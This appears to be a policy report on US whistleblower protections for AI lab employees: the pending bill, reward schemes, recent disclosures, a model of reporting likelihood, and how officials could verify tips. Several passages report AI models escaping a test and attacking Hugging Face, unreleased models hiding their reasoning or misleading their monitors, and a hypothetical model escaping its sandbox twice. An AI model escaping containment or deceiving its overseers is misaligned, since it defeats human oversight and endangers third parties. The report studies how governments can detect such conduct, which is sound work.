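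The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, which leaves a gap for monitoring. A researcher might tell CAISI that an unreleased model is extraordinarily good at hacking and that the company is handling it carefully. Officials would badly want to know this, but the researcher hasn't described a failure. The bill also protects people only against an employer that pays them. An evaluation group such as METR, which took no payment for its work at Anthropic, would have no remedy under the bill if a developer cut off its access after a critical report.

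The bill doesn't offer rewards. The SEC, by contrast, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). At those rates, a reward equal to the $2 million that Kokotajlo risked would require a penalty of about $7 million to $20 million. The Defense Production Act's maximum fine of $10,000 would yield a reward of $3,000 at most. Rewards of this kind would work for AI only if Congress also created much larger penalties, or paid for useful information whether or not anyone had broken the law.

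The Senate sent the bill to its health, education and labor committee. Twenty-two groups backed it in a letter to the committee's chairman, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The final text of the defense bill was due in December. The Great American AI Act, a much broader draft, has its own version of the protections.

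### What employees revealed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent disclosures reached the public through social media or reporters, so officials could have learned of them from the news. Nobody outside government knows how many employees have reported to officials privately.

| Made public | What employees disclosed | Delay | Known government response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Meta had briefed Chinese officials on AI, a former executive testified | About ten years | A Senate hearing |
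| September 8, 2026 | A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic said neither was acting responsibly | None; it described current conduct | Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development |
| September 29, 2026 | OpenAI executives had dismissed warnings about monitoring during tests | Months after the warnings, 80 days after the Hugging Face attack | No response aimed at the warnings; the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI over safety incidents in October |
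| October 9, 2026 | Three former OpenAI employees said it had fired them over safety speech or work with outside researchers | About a week | None reported |
| November 24, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that many employees thought unsafe to release | None; the models were still internal | None reported |

In the oldest case, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy executive who left in 2017, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had begun briefing Chinese officials on AI and other technologies in 2015. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". A government could learn something about the company's past conduct from testimony given so long after she left, but very little about its current models.

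Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted far more attention. Coxon, who had worked on pre-training, wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the warning was unusual because staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with it.

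Coxon's warning gave officials almost nothing to investigate, because it was a judgment about how two companies behave rather than an account of a particular model or event, but it may have changed what the companies did. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that within days, Amodei called for slower development and promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. If the companies keep these promises, Coxon's warning may have helped outside evaluators get access that provides better information than the warning did.

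Two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures. Months later, its models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

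An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for them, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. The employees had already reached the top executives, so a better internal channel would have helped only if someone outside the company could also read the reports. If the same emails had gone to a regulator, officials could have asked about the test network before the attack. None of the other sources could have warned them, because the evidence was inside the company and nothing had gone wrong yet.

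The November disclosures concerned models that may never be released. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates spoke to Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. Some staff wanted to keep future models inside the company, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

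Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither reply, as Mills reports it, contradicts the central claim. OpenAI had announced in September that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, which fits what the employees said.

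### Who knows, and who talks

Employees are the only source in this report that can reveal a model its developer has told nobody about. Whether they will is hard to predict, but it depends heavily on how many of them know. If *n* people know about a hidden model and each has a probability *p* of reporting it within a year, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p*, the chance that any one person who knows will report, is 1% (an invented figure), and that people decide independently. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%, and with five it is 5%. A company that restricts a project to a small team therefore makes a report much less likely, even if its only aim is to protect the model from theft. Firing someone who speaks up can also lower *p* for everyone else.

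This is why the disputes over dismissals matter to a government, whoever is right. The three employees OpenAI fired say the company used pretexts, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In January, OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch weeks earlier. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove a firing like this was retaliation, and that the remaining staff will decide for themselves why it happened.

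Former employees may feel freer to talk, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly. METR estimates that leading models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can handle, doubled about every four months in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, someone who left a year ago last saw models that could handle tasks about an eighth as long as current models can.

People also report for mixed reasons. A fired employee may be angry, a current one may want a rival project to fail, and someone who believes AI could kill everyone may assume the worst about an ambiguous test result. An honest employee can also be wrong. Someone on the testing team might see a model escape and never learn that the security team fixed the cause the same day.

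A whistleblower channel attracts many useless tips. In its 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An AI agency would probably get fewer, but it would still need staff who know enough about reinforcement learning to tell a worrying report from a confused one, and CAISI's $10 million budget wouldn't pay for many of them.

Employees also have to trust whoever reads the tip. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to assess AI's risks within 120 days. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. An Anthropic employee with a safety concern might reasonably worry that the task force would use their tip against the company.

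### What companies may keep secret

The reasons companies have for keeping trade secrets and details of escapes from the public also apply to what their staff reveal. Researchers also need to be able to argue about an alarming result before it appears in a newspaper. If every internal message might become public, people will write fewer of them, which will leave investigators with less evidence.

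These arguments support confidentiality, but they don't justify a ban on criticism. OpenAI could have protected its training methods without forbidding former employees to say they thought the company was reckless. The case for secrecy is also weaker when a report goes only to officials. The federal bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to journalists.

That compromise makes sense only if officials act. The OpenAI employees who spoke to The New York Times went to the paper after executives had dismissed their concerns, and an employee whom a regulator ignores will be tempted to go to the press too. The EU directive protects some public disclosures when authorities haven't acted in time or the danger is imminent. Congress could copy that rule without protecting the disclosure of details such as model weights or instructions for an attack.

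The bill protects only a "lawful act", which leaves open how much evidence an employee can take. Someone who copies test logs to support a report may be breaking a valid confidentiality agreement, and the company can then truthfully say it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Employees would be safer if they could tell officials which records exist and where they are kept, and let the government obtain them.

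### Checking a tip

Suppose an engineer tells the Commerce Department that a developer has used an unreleased model since June to run most of its experiments, and that the model has twice escaped its sandbox. Officials should first find out which parts the engineer saw and which came from colleagues. They also need dates, the project's internal name, the computing cluster it ran on and the names of the logs that would have recorded an escape, because a vague tip is hard to act on even if it's true.

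They can then compare the story with evidence from outside the company. Chip and power estimates can show whether the developer had enough computing power to train such a model. Published risk reports might mention an unnamed internal model, and a cloud provider or a hacked organization might have its own record of the escape. These comparisons can show that the story is impossible, but they seldom confirm that it is true.

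Confirming a tip usually requires the company's records or more witnesses. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways to verify a future international ban on some AI research, and several would also work for an ordinary tip. Inspectors could interview researchers separately, as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them interview staff at chemical plants. They could ask for experiment records, which researchers tend to keep for their own work. They could also ask five or more employees from different divisions to sign a statement that the alleged project doesn't exist, so that a cover-up would require several people to lie. Scher also lists polygraphs, but concedes that scientists haven't shown they are reliable for screening.

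Checking a tip in more than one way is worthwhile. If ten of 100 tips are accurate, a check that confirms 90% of accurate tips and 10% of false ones would confirm nine of each, so only half the confirmed tips would be accurate. A second, independent check of those 18 tips, with the same error rates, would leave about eight accurate tips and one false one. A colleague's account and a server log are probably independent, but the accounts of two colleagues who heard the same rumor are not.

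To check the engineer's claim about what the model can do, officials would have to test the model. They can ask the developer for access. If it refuses, they can try to compel it to hand over records under the Defense Production Act, if that power is still in force, or through a congressional subpoena.

The request can expose the engineer. If eight people know about the project and officials ask the company about it by name, managers have eight suspects. Officials could instead send every leading developer the same questions about internal models and escapes, and ask for logs covering several months. That would make more work for companies nobody has accused, but it would hide the source and might turn up unreported cases.
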